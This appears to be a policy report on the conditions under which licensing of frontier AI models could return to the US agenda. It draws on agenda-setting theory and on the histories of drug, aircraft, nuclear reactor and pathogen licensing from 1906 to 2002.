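# Conditions under which frontier AI licensing could return to the US agenda

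## What licensing is, and what it means for it to return

Frontier AI licensing is regulation that bars developers from training or releasing a powerful AI model until the government approves it. "Frontier" models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The United States already requires such approval for new medicines, aircraft designs and nuclear plants, but no act of Congress requires it for AI. The idea was prominent in Washington in 2023, when its supporters included OpenAI's chief executive. It faded in 2024 and 2025 and returned in 2026.

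Four things might explain why licensing returns or make its return last: a major incident, clear evidence that models help people carry out biological or cyber attacks, a habit of treating AI as a matter of national security, and the government's leverage as a military customer. Weighing them requires a precise definition of a license and an account of how proposals get onto the government's agenda.

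### The parts of a license

Driver licensing has all the parts of a licensing system: a covered activity (driving on public roads), a ban on that activity until the state lifts it for a particular person, a standard (the written and road tests), a decision-maker (the motor vehicle department), a burden of proof, and a penalty for driving without a license. The burden of proof is on learners, who have to show that they are competent; the examiner does not have to show that they are dangerous. The ban makes passing the tests mandatory, and the standard keeps approval from depending on an official's discretion alone.

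The burden of proof is the part of licensing that matters most for AI, because it determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. If nobody can show that a model is safe, licensing keeps it unreleased, while ordinary liability law lets the developer sell it and face claims only after someone is harmed. Such cases would probably be common. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, lists designing reliable safety experiments as a major obstacle to its own scheme.

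*Certified Safe* uses the term "approval regulation" for rules under which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. Federal administrative law uses the word "license" more broadly. The definition in the National Archives' copy of the *Administrative Procedure Act* includes permits, certificates, charters, memberships and registrations. The dispute over AI is about prior approval with the burden of proof on the applicant, and this report uses "license" in that narrower sense.

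Several milder instruments often appear in the same bills as licensing, and it is easy to mistake them for it.

| Instrument | What it involves | Example outside AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | A firm gives the government its name and details | Food factories register with the Food and Drug Administration but need no approval from it to open |
| Advance notice | A firm tells the government before it acts | Companies planning a large merger notify the antitrust agencies and wait, usually 30 days |
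| Voluntary testing | A firm chooses to let an outsider test its product | A toaster maker sends a new model to a private safety laboratory |
| Audit | An outsider checks a firm's records or practices against a standard | Accountants examine a public company's books each year |
| Incident reporting | A firm tells the government after something goes wrong | Airlines report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board |
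| Recall order | The government makes a firm repair or withdraw a product already on sale | Federal regulators order a carmaker to fix a defective model that needed no federal approval before sale |

Merger notice comes closest to a license, since the companies must wait for a period before merging. But if the government does nothing, the merger can go ahead, and to stop it permanently the government normally has to prove its case in court. A drug that needs a license, by contrast, stays off the market until the regulator approves it.

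Advance notice can also grow into a license in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lays out one such path. Companies would begin by telling the government about planned training runs. As models became more capable, regulators could ask for a risk assessment before each run, perhaps as a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, companies could need the regulators' approval before training, as is already required for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A bill that requires only notice is therefore not a licensing bill, though it may create the office and paperwork that a license would later use.

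### What the government could license

A license could attach to the developer, the training run, the release, or access by particular users. These options address different dangers, and a regime could combine them.

Licensing the developer means approving an organization, much as regulators do when they charter a bank. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes something close to this, a development license that would require a company to protect its models against theft, keep registers of safety incidents and assess the risks before a new training run. Most of those conditions concern the company's conduct, whatever model it is building.

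A release license is the more familiar kind, and *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that it resembles the licenses for other high-risk activities. The objection is that release comes too late. Someone can steal or leak a model before then, and developers use new models internally and give them to paid testers, so a model may have large effects before its release. "Release" can also mean two different things, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) separates. One is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone can then copy. The other is giving customers access through an API while the model stays on the developer's servers. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a strong reason to require approval before they are published, even if recall orders would be enough for an API, which the developer can shut off.

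Licensing the training run addresses theft and internal use, but it requires the regulator to decide before anyone knows what the model can do. *Certified Safe* therefore splits the decision. A developer planning a run above some large threshold of computing power would first apply for a training authorization, submitting details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and evidence that the agreed security measures are in place. While monitoring training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the results met the requirements, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions of release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards. The scheme is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types.

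*Certified Safe* argues for such a scheme partly because few companies can afford to train models this large, and they build them in a fairly standard sequence, which leaves obvious places for a checkpoint. But it concedes that computing power may be a poor filter that catches harmless models, and that a developer could use an unapproved model in-house without telling anyone. The second problem seems more serious because, unlike an airline flying an uncertified airliner, a company can run an unlicensed model on its own servers with little for outsiders to see.

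The narrowest option is to license access. The model stays on sale, but some customers, or some uses such as advanced hacking, need government approval. This works only while the developer keeps the weights to itself. It also doesn't address any danger from the company's own use of the model.

### Three senses of "return"

People can disagree about whether licensing has returned because they mean different things by it. It could mean that members of Congress have put forward serious proposals, with bill text, sponsors and an agency to run the system. It could also mean de facto licensing, in which developers wait for officials' consent before releasing a model, although no law requires them to. The most demanding meaning is statutory licensing, in which an act of Congress is in force, with stated standards, procedures and appeals.

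By December 2026 Congress had serious proposals before it, but no licensing statute was in force. The executive branch also had a practice that worked like licensing, which grew partly out of Executive Order 14409, on reviewing models with strong hacking abilities. This practice came before the bills, so proposals, practice and statute need not come in a fixed order.

De facto licensing differs from statutory licensing largely in what a refused company can do. Under section 558 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency may impose a sanction or issue a substantive order only within the jurisdiction that the law gives it. Without a licensing statute, officials who ask a developer to wait must therefore rely on some other power or on the company's goodwill. However, the section's rules on applications apply to a license "required by law", which a de facto license by definition is not.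 A company that officials keep waiting may have no published standard to meet and no appeal. A later president can also drop or tighten the practice without a vote in Congress.

### Kingdon: problems, proposals and politics

The best-known account of how an issue comes to get serious attention in Washington is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon. He based it on interviews with more than 240 people involved in federal policymaking, mostly on health and transport, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. Kingdon was adapting an older theory of how organizations decide. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen argued in 1972 that problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing exist separately and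 meet in unpredictable combinations, like the contents of a garbage can, so decisions do not pass through orderly stages.

Kingdon sorted the contents into three "streams". The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials notice a condition when a statistic worsens, reports come in on how an existing program is doing, or a disaster strikes. The policy stream holds the proposals that specialists draft, criticize and revise, often for years, until colleagues find them acceptable. The politics stream consists of elections, party control, interest groups and the national mood. Each stream runs largely on its own timetable. When a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics coincide, a "policy window" opens briefly. Advocates who have been waiting with a proposal, whom Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs", can then push it through.

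Attention shifts quickly from one problem to the next, but a usable solution takes a long time to develop. Cairney and Jones (2016) explain in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* that policy entrepreneurs therefore prepare solutions before the problems arrive. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add in *Multiple streams analysis* that even a dramatic shift of attention may change little unless policymakers are both willing and able to act on the problem.

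On this view, an AI disaster would likely lead to hearings and little else if no licensing bill had already been drafted. A well-drafted bill would likely make no progress while officials saw no pressing problem, and a hostile Congress or president could block it even when they did. If Congress did act, it would likely act on something close to an existing proposal. The licensing plans of 2023 failed, but on this view they were still useful because they put a worked-out solution into circulation.

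Mucciaroni's main objection is that nothing could prove the model wrong. An agenda consists, by definition, of conditions that powerful people regard as problems, and no issue stays on it if those people firmly oppose it. So whenever an issue gets attention, an analyst can look back and find all three streams in place. Mucciaroni also finds the model better at explaining when agendas change than why, because it largely leaves out things that change slowly. In the 1930s, whether a government adopted Keynesian economics depended partly on which institutions ran its economic policy and whether Keynesians could reach them. The equivalents for AI would be constitutional protection of speech or the lack of a federal agency with authority over AI models, neither of which changes quickly.

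Kingdon's followers have done little to fix this. Cairney and Jones read 41 studies that another specialist had chosen as good applications of the approach, and judged that only a few engaged with policy theory in any depth. They think this is because a researcher can write a publishable case study after reading one book, or a couple of its chapters. Mucciaroni's objection is right about the model as a whole but weaker against its particular claims. For example, events could contradict the claim that Congress will not license AI after a disaster unless a bill was ready beforehand.

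### Birkland: what a disaster can and cannot do

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland thought that too broad to study. In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, he examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and reserved the term for events of that sort. Under his definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, and that harm must affect or threaten a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time.

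A near miss can therefore count. A laboratory test showing that a model could break into power stations would fit much of the definition because it reveals a possible harm, but it would fail the last condition if officials heard about it in a private briefing weeks before the public did. A steady rise in test scores is what Kingdon called an indicator, which is a different route onto the agenda. The distinction is not sharp, because, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, indicators that pile up very fast can force an issue onto the agenda much as a disaster does. Case counts did so in the 2014 Ebola epidemic.

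Birkland (2019) argues in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that an event raises attention and at first widens the range of proposed remedies, as advocates present what they already wanted as a response to it. The range later shrinks as the costs and legal limits of each remedy become clear, so supporters of change have to act at once, while defenders of the status quo can often wait. This account retracts much of Birkland's early work, which implied that an event reveals the real causes of a problem and so narrows the debate.

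The cases support this unevenly. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets. Congress passed harsher criminal penalties and funding for school security, which were among the few measures within its legal and political reach. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did no visible damage, and the nuclear industry presented it as proof that its layers of safeguards worked. An AI company whose safeguards stopped an attack halfway could make the same argument. DeLeo and colleagues add, from disaster research, that single events tend not to open policy windows because experience of a problem has to accumulate.

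Birkland acknowledges that the theory is "entirely retrodictive", because nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects appear. Researchers also tend to choose fields where disasters are common, so they may be picking cases that suit the theory. Fixing the test in advance partly addresses these problems. Under Birkland's definition, if licensing returned because of private briefings about a model's abilities, before any public harm, that would count against focusing events as the cause. Birkland's work looked for an event's effects over the following two years, so by that standard a statute prompted by an AI incident in the summer of 2026 would have to pass by the summer of 2028.

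## 1906 to 1962: how deaths led to licensing of medicines and aircraft

Proposals to license AI models usually borrow from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The familiar account that people died and Congress then required approval is roughly right for medicines but mostly wrong for aircraft. For medicines, it took two laws, passed 24 years apart. Federal licensing of planes and pilots began in 1926, largely because the industry wanted it, and the deaths of the 1950s mainly changed who controlled the airspace.

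### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 act

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let companies sell new medicines without government approval. FDA historian John Swann explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the law mainly banned adulterated drugs and set a few labeling rules. Officials could act only against a drug already on sale, and only if they found a problem with its contents or label. Even then, they struggled to prosecute companies for false claims of a cure.

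By the 1930s few people defended the 1906 act, but reformers and industry disagreed bitterly about what should replace it. Makers of patent medicines fought the early reform bills, as did newspapers that depended on their advertising. S. 5, the bill that eventually became law, passed the Senate in March 1937 and then remained pending in the House (Wikipedia, *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*). According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981), the two sides had settled most of their arguments by that year, but Congress had stalled.

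That September the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an infection drug that doctors had used safely for some time as a tablet and powder. The company's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Massengill checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments under the name Elixir Sulfanilamide. The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

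Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine notes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, reading thousands of order slips and tracking down 200 traveling salesmen. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and the unrecovered gallons caused all the deaths.

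Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, was already pressing for a stronger law. He complained publicly that his agency had to rely on a "technical and trivial" labeling charge, and he listed other recent drug poisonings. Dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people, and cinchophen had caused fatal liver damage. Those harms had built up for years without Congress passing a bill, whereas the elixir killed people very suddenly and the cause was obvious.

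President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, a little over eight months after the American Medical Association received the first reports of deaths. According to *Part II*, a chapter of FDA's own history, the public outcry reshaped the bill's drug provisions and pushed the bill through after it had languished for five years. Ballentine writes that the section on new drugs, which contained the licensing system, was added to prevent another such disaster.

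This only partly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. A bill was already pending, as that account predicts, but its most important clause was added late. An AI bill that began with reporting duties or audits could gain a licensing clause in the same way, so the bills pending before a crisis may be a poor guide to how strict the resulting law will be.

The new section required a company to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA did not act on an application within 60 days, the application took effect automatically. In this respect the system resembled merger notice, although the FDA had more power than the antitrust agencies do, because it could hold up a drug by finding the company's evidence inadequate.

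The 1938 act did not explicitly require that a drug work, and it left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. But according to *Elixirs, diluents*, a journal article on the disaster, it changed the FDA from an agency that had mostly confiscated adulterated drugs into one that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The next reform began with concern about drug prices. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry and heard about enormous markups. He was thinking mainly of changing patent law, but then a former company executive, complaining about misleading advertisements, remarked that some of the products didn't work at all. Kefauver's 1961 bill therefore also gave the FDA more control over how companies tested drugs. The industry opposed it stridently,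 according to FDA historian Swann, and so did the American Medical Association and many medical researchers. Some Democrats also opposed the bill, and the Kennedy White House did not help at first.

Meanwhile, in September 1960, a Cincinnati company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that also seemed to relieve morning sickness. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research, and she returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her. In early 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

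Late that year a pediatrician in Germany and a gynecologist in Australia independently linked thalidomide to clusters of babies born with stunted or missing limbs. Swann puts the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects, plus an unknown number of stillbirths; *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts it above 10,000. The United States had about 17 cases, including roughly seven in which the parents had brought the drug in from abroad.

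The other ten or so came from the company's "trial". Thalidomide was not licensed for sale, but an exemption for research allowed the company to supply it to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. The FDA had assumed that a few dozen clinicians were testing the drug.

It took deliberate effort to bring the scandal to public attention. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a cardiologist at Johns Hopkins who had seen the injured children in Europe, described them to Kelsey and a colleague, and she later informed Congress. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, but interest faded. Kefauver's bill was struggling, so he and his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which put her resistance to the drug on its front page in July. President Kennedy warned the country about the drug in August.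 The amendments became law on October 10, about three months after the *Post*'s story but most of a year after doctors had identified the cause.

Thalidomide hardly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because officials knew of the danger months before most of the public did. It became one when a senator who wanted to pass a bill found a newspaper that would print the story. The case is hard to classify under any test that separates public disasters from private warnings, because officials can hold a warning for months and then release it when it is useful to them.

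The law that followed also did not match the problem very well. US Congress' *Public Law 87-781* (1962) is best known for requiring proof that new drugs are effective as well as safe. That requirement would have done little to stop thalidomide, which seemed to work as a sedative and which Kelsey had kept off the market under the safety rule of 1938. The requirement came out of Kefauver's hearings but became law because of the thalidomide tragedy.

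Other provisions did address what had gone wrong. Companies now had to obtain patients' informed consent, and the FDA gained closer supervision of clinical trials. A new drug now needed the agency's approval, whereas before it was cleared automatically if the agency did not act. The FDA also took over regulation of prescription drug advertising and got better access to companies' records. The crisis helped the parts of the bill that could be presented as safety measures, but the amendments left out prices and patents, Kefauver's original subject.

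*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), an article on the 1938 act by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, calls accounts like these the "tragedy narrative." In this narrative, a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, and the outcry drives elected officials to regulate. The article presents this as the main alternative to capture theory, which holds that regulation serves the industry it covers. It also draws on Senate hearings from 1933, 1934 and 1935, so the argument over a new law was well under way before Massengill shipped its elixir.

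Carpenter's longer history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, gives the agency's officials a larger role. According to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review from the Reason Foundation, which generally favors less regulation, Carpenter documents how officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence and to change how drug companies and doctors worked. The two disasters support that emphasis. Campbell was ready with an explanation of the elixir deaths that implied a new law was needed, and the public knew of thalidomide partly because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve it.

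The 1906 act created a body of inspectors and chemists who knew the limits of their powers from daily work, and Congress could give them the new task in 1938. AI has no close equivalent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, can describe what it finds, but it has never had the power to seize a product. Officials who have never enforced a weak law are less able to show Congress where it fails.

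### Aircraft: licensing that the industry wanted

American airlines in the early 1920s had inadequate planes, hardly any airports, no liability insurance and a skeptical public. Companies with money in aviation feared chaos from untested aircraft and unqualified pilots, so they pressed the federal government for safety standards, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* considers this a slight exaggeration.

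Several early bills failed despite industry support because manufacturers distrusted each other, congressional committees protected their jurisdictions, and Hoover alienated congressmen by mishandling a draft. In 1925 Congress agreed to pay private companies to carry airmail. This brought in large investors, and Downs thinks it made some kind of federal regulation inevitable.

Accidents also mattered, but indirectly. After the Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm and a Navy seaplane went missing on its way to Hawaii, General Billy Mitchell, an Army flier, accused the administration of criminal neglect and demanded new legislation. His allies in Congress wanted one cabinet department for all aviation, military and civil. President Coolidge disliked the idea and its likely cost, but worried that it would pass if he did nothing, so he appointed a board under Dwight Morrow, a banker and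 old friend. The board heard 99 witnesses and reported in little more than a month. It rejected the single department and recommended a small aviation bureau inside the Commerce Department. Coolidge then told congressional leaders that he wanted a law that followed the report and went no further.

Coolidge, who was reluctant to regulate, thus backed a modest licensing law partly to avoid a more expensive reorganization. Opponents still objected to the cost of airports, the power the bill gave to the Commerce Secretary, and its effect on landowners' rights to the air above their land. The most serious objection was that the federal government would be regulating flights within a single state. The final bill limited federal licensing to interstate and international aviation, though everyone using the airways had to obey federal traffic rules. It also dropped criminal penalties and strengthened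 civil ones. Coolidge signed it on May 20, 1926.

The first regulations followed that December. General Aviation News (2011) reports that the airworthiness section was seven pages long. A fully loaded plane had to fly for half an hour to show that it was stable, then make five figure eights around two markers 1,500 feet apart, at an altitude of 1,000 feet, without varying by more than 200 feet. Pilots also needed certificates. A newspaper notice headed *Must Register Planes* warned that flying without the right papers could cost $500. The tests were crude, but a manufacturer could know in advance what a plane had to do to pass.

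### From the Grand Canyon to the Federal Aviation Act

Thirty years later, air traffic had more than doubled since the end of the Second World War, but controllers away from the big airports still had no radar and tracked planes from radioed position reports. Midair collisions were common. FAA (2022) counts 65 in the United States between 1950 and 1955, and another FAA history counts 80. They attracted little notice because they mostly involved small planes and killed few people at a time.

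A study group told the White House in December 1955 that the system was close to breaking down. In February 1956 President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, to plan a new one. That same month the director of the Flight Safety Foundation warned that a collision between two large airliners was the worst thing that could happen to aviation.

On June 30, a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart, with planned altitudes 2,000 feet apart. FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* reconstructs what followed. The TWA crew asked to climb to United's altitude of 21,000 feet, and controllers refused. The crew then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, which the rules allowed if the pilots took responsibility for watching for other aircraft. This put the TWA plane at 21,000 feet as well. By about 10:13, a controller in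 Salt Lake City had reports showing both planes at the same height and due to cross the same line at 10:31. The planes were in uncontrolled airspace, so he had no duty to warn them, and he did not. They collided over the Grand Canyon at about 10:31, killing all 128 people aboard.

Investigators found nothing wrong with either aircraft. Both were flying by the rules, and the Civil Aeronautics Board concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time. More licensing of planes or pilots would not have prevented the crash, and Congress added none. It first increased funding for modernizing the airways. The Commerce Secretary had thought $5 million a year ample for this. According to FAA World's *FAA's Silver Anniversary* (1983), the figure more than tripled the year after the crash and reached 25 times the original the year after that. The Navy and the civil authorities, who had argued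 for years over which navigation equipment to adopt, compromised within two months.

Reorganization took longer. Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency, with a temporary board to begin the technical work. Congress created the board in August 1957, following Curtis's draft almost word for word, and asked for a plan for the permanent agency by January 15, 1959. Before that deadline, an Air Force fighter hit an airliner near Las Vegas on April 21, 1958, killing 49 people, and a military training jet hit another over Maryland on May 20, killing 12.

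The day after the Maryland collision, Senator Mike Monroney and 33 co-sponsors introduced a bill to create a Federal Aviation Agency. Time's *The Bird Watcher* describes Monroney and his staff scrapping the old aviation laws and starting again after the two collisions. They could work that fast because Curtis had published a blueprint a year before. In his *Special Message to the Congress* on June 13, Eisenhower (1958) said he had meant to send his proposal early in the next session, but the Maryland collision had persuaded him not to wait.

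The bill met little open opposition. The resistance had come from inside the government, from the Commerce and Defense departments, which each stood to lose authority. Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* describes a meeting on June 3 at which the president made sure both would give way. The administration then amended the bill so that the agency would answer to the president and include military officers. Both chambers passed it by voice vote, and Eisenhower signed it on August 23.

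The law came almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon crash but only three months after the Maryland collision. Birkland's two-year test would therefore attribute the temporary board to the Grand Canyon crash, the worst air disaster the country had suffered, but the agency to the Maryland collision, which killed 12. Neither attribution is satisfactory, because the Grand Canyon crash made the system's failure common knowledge and the later collisions brought forward by some months a law that Congress had already asked for. Gelder (1959), writing soon afterwards in *Air Law*, likewise thought that it had taken several major tragedies to awaken Congress.

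The new agency took over the licensing system from its predecessors. Under US Congress' *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* (1958), a type certificate approves a design, a production certificate allows the manufacturer to make copies, and an airworthiness certificate covers each individual plane. The agency must certify any design that meets the published minimum standards. Before revoking a certificate, it must normally give its reasons and let the holder answer them. The holder can then appeal to the Civil Aeronautics Board, a separate body that also kept the job of investigating accidents, and then to the courts. In an emergency the agency can act at once, but the Board must decide any appeal within 60 days.

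### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 1938, 1958 and 1962, Congress already had a bill or an official plan before the decisive event. This supports the claim that a disaster produces a statute only when someone has prepared one. The support is limited because all three episodes ended in a law, and crises that led to no licensing are a harder test of the claim. The cases do show that Congress can act quickly once a proposal exists, since each law took less than nine months from the event that finally prompted it.

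Drug safety was easier to test in 1938 than the safety of frontier AI is today. A few animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have shown that the elixir was lethal. Congress could require proof of safety because any competent laboratory could supply some. No similarly simple test shows that a frontier model is safe. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends a good deal of preparation first. It makes three urgent recommendations, and four more that the government should seriously pursue before it applies approval regulation to frontier models.

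History gives some reason to think that a licensing law can come before good tests and then push companies to develop them. The FDA began requiring randomized controlled trials, now the standard evidence for a new drug, through its interpretation of the 1962 law, after Congress had passed it. The aircraft rules of 1926 began with simple tests such as flying figure eights. An expert committee that helped prepare for the 1926 law told Congress not to expect perfection in a first statute. The risk is that a weak test leads the government to approve a dangerous product. That risk is greater for an AI model, which may be able to do things nobody thought to test.

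General-purpose models are also harder to fit into a system that judges a product for a stated use. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, at particular doses. It handles some AI in the same way. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the agency had cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. Examiners can measure how well software finds tumors in scans, but a frontier model may write a poem, a contract and a piece of attack software for the same customer. A regulator could still license such a model by testing only whether it can do a few specified dangerous things. That would be closer to the safety rule of 1938 than to the test of 1962, which also covers whether the product works.

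The Grand Canyon crash exposed a risk that neither kind of test would catch. Two certified planes with qualified crews, each following the rules, collided because nobody was responsible for keeping them apart. AI agents from different companies increasingly deal with each other directly, and approving each model separately would not reveal how they interact. Aviation addressed this problem by adding a traffic system to its licenses, which cost far more than the licenses themselves.

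The company could not sell thalidomide, so it gave the drug to more than 1,000 doctors and called this research. The same weakness seems likely to recur in AI licensing. If a license covered only a model's public release, a developer could still distribute the model before approval, unless the law also limited who could have it and on what terms.

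## 1946 to 2006: licensing on security grounds, and crises that produced none

The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 followed deaths or injuries, but Congress has also created licenses without such harm, and has not always created them after it. Private nuclear power came under license without an accident, and the first controls on dangerous pathogens followed a mail-order purchase that harmed nobody. After a gas leak in India killed thousands of people, Congress only required American chemical plants to disclose more.

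### Atomic energy: a license that opened an industry

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put nuclear technology almost entirely in government hands. A five-member Atomic Energy Commission owned all the fissionable material in the country and nearly all the facilities that could produce it. Anyone who disclosed atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. An earlier bill, which President Truman endorsed in October 1945, had stalled in the Senate over provisions that seemed to preserve the military's influence, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

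Section 7 of the act allowed the Commission to license commercial uses. But the Commission first had to send Congress a report on the proposed use and wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. With narrow exceptions, the Commission also could not license anything that produced fissionable material. Uranium reactors make plutonium as they run, so this ruled out most private nuclear power stations. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker 2000), an official history, calls the result a virtual government monopoly.

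Congress ended the monopoly in 1954, before the country had a commercial reactor that could have an accident. Walker finds that a need for electricity had little to do with the timing. Officials feared falling behind Britain and, worse, the Soviet Union, which might attract countries short of power. They also wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. Companies told Congress in 1953 that they could make no progress while the government kept the technical data secret.

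Section 101 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* required a license to make, own or transfer a reactor. Electric utilities gained a freedom from this, because the law had previously excluded them, whereas drug makers had lost one when licensing arrived in their industry in 1938.

An AI statute could come about in a similar way, without a disaster. If officials are already holding models back informally, developers may decide they would be better off with a law that sets standards and lets them appeal. The 1954 act gave applicants hearings and court review. But AI companies own their models and can release them unless someone stops them, so they have less to gain from a license than the utilities did.

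The Commission licensed reactors in two steps. A utility first submitted a safety analysis of its planned reactor and, if the Commission accepted it, received a construction permit. Once the plant was complete and had met the safety requirements, the utility received a license to load fuel and operate. Reactor designs were too new and too varied for general standards, so the Commission judged each application separately, with advice from a committee of outside experts. The scheme for AI in *Certified Safe* has much the same structure, with one approval before training and another before release.

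The first step was easy to pass. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The outside experts reported that they had too little information to be confident it could run there without endangering the public. The Commission issued the permit anyway. The burden of proof was formally on the applicant, but it meant little because the agency was willing to settle the safety questions later. An AI regulator could likewise approve a training run before settling whether the model would be safe. If the finished model then failed review, the regulator would have to refuse it after the developer had spent heavily on it.

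The Commission had reason to be lenient because Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. For reactors that had not yet proved commercially practical, the 1954 act allowed only the "minimum amount" of regulation consistent with safety and security. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology at birth. Critics later compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse. In 1974 Congress moved licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although President Nixon had asked for a new agency mainly to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo. An AI licensing office would face a similar conflict if it belonged to a department whose main job was to help American technology companies compete.

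### Pathogens: from shipping to possession

In 1995 an Ohio white supremacist, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered freeze-dried plague bacteria from a repository in Maryland. The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail* reports that a telephone operator at the repository alerted the authorities, and police seized the sample before anyone revived the bacteria. A state health spokesman called the immediate threat to the public "probably minimal". Harris later pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, and received 18 months' probation.

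The prosecution depended on the lies in his order. At the time, according to the National Select Agent Registry, laboratories and individuals did not need a license or registration to transfer a pathogen within the United States, and they did not have to report the transfer. The plague case made this legal gap obvious without anyone falling ill. The FDA had been in a similar position in 1937, when it could seize a poison only because the label was wrong.

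Congress responded within about a year, as part of the much broader *Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996*. Section 511 required the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From April 1997, laboratories that sent or received a listed agent had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to testimony to the U.S. Congress (1998), the sender and recipient both completed a form giving their registration numbers, the amount of the agent and its intended use, and a copy went to the CDC.

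The rules did not cover a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* explains that criminal law banned having a pathogen only "for use as a weapon". Prosecutors therefore had to prove what the owner meant to do with it. Burnham (1999), in *Threat of Bioterrorism in America*, told a House subcommittee on the FBI's behalf that the statutes had "significant gaps". President Clinton's Domestic Policy Council had a draft that would have required people to tell the government if they had listed agents. The American Society for Microbiology, whose members would have to comply, told the House that it strongly supported registration. Congress still did not close the gap for more than two years.

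In October 2001, four letters containing anthrax went through the mail. They made 22 people ill, killing five of them, and decontaminating the offices cost more than $23 million, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. That month, Congress restricted access to listed biological agents in the USA PATRIOT Act. In *Senate Hearing 107-656*, a senator found it amazing that an ordinary citizen could legally have stockpiled anthrax until a few weeks earlier. The House passed *HR 3160*, which set a prison term of up to five years for knowingly possessing a listed agent without registering. The final law, enacted in June 2002, required registration and background checks for possession.

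This registration is a license, because a laboratory cannot lawfully work with a listed pathogen until officials approve it. The microbiologists' society told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2001) that registration was "tantamount to certification" because the government could use it to control who had access. The label an AI bill gives its main requirement is an equally unreliable guide to whether that requirement is a license.

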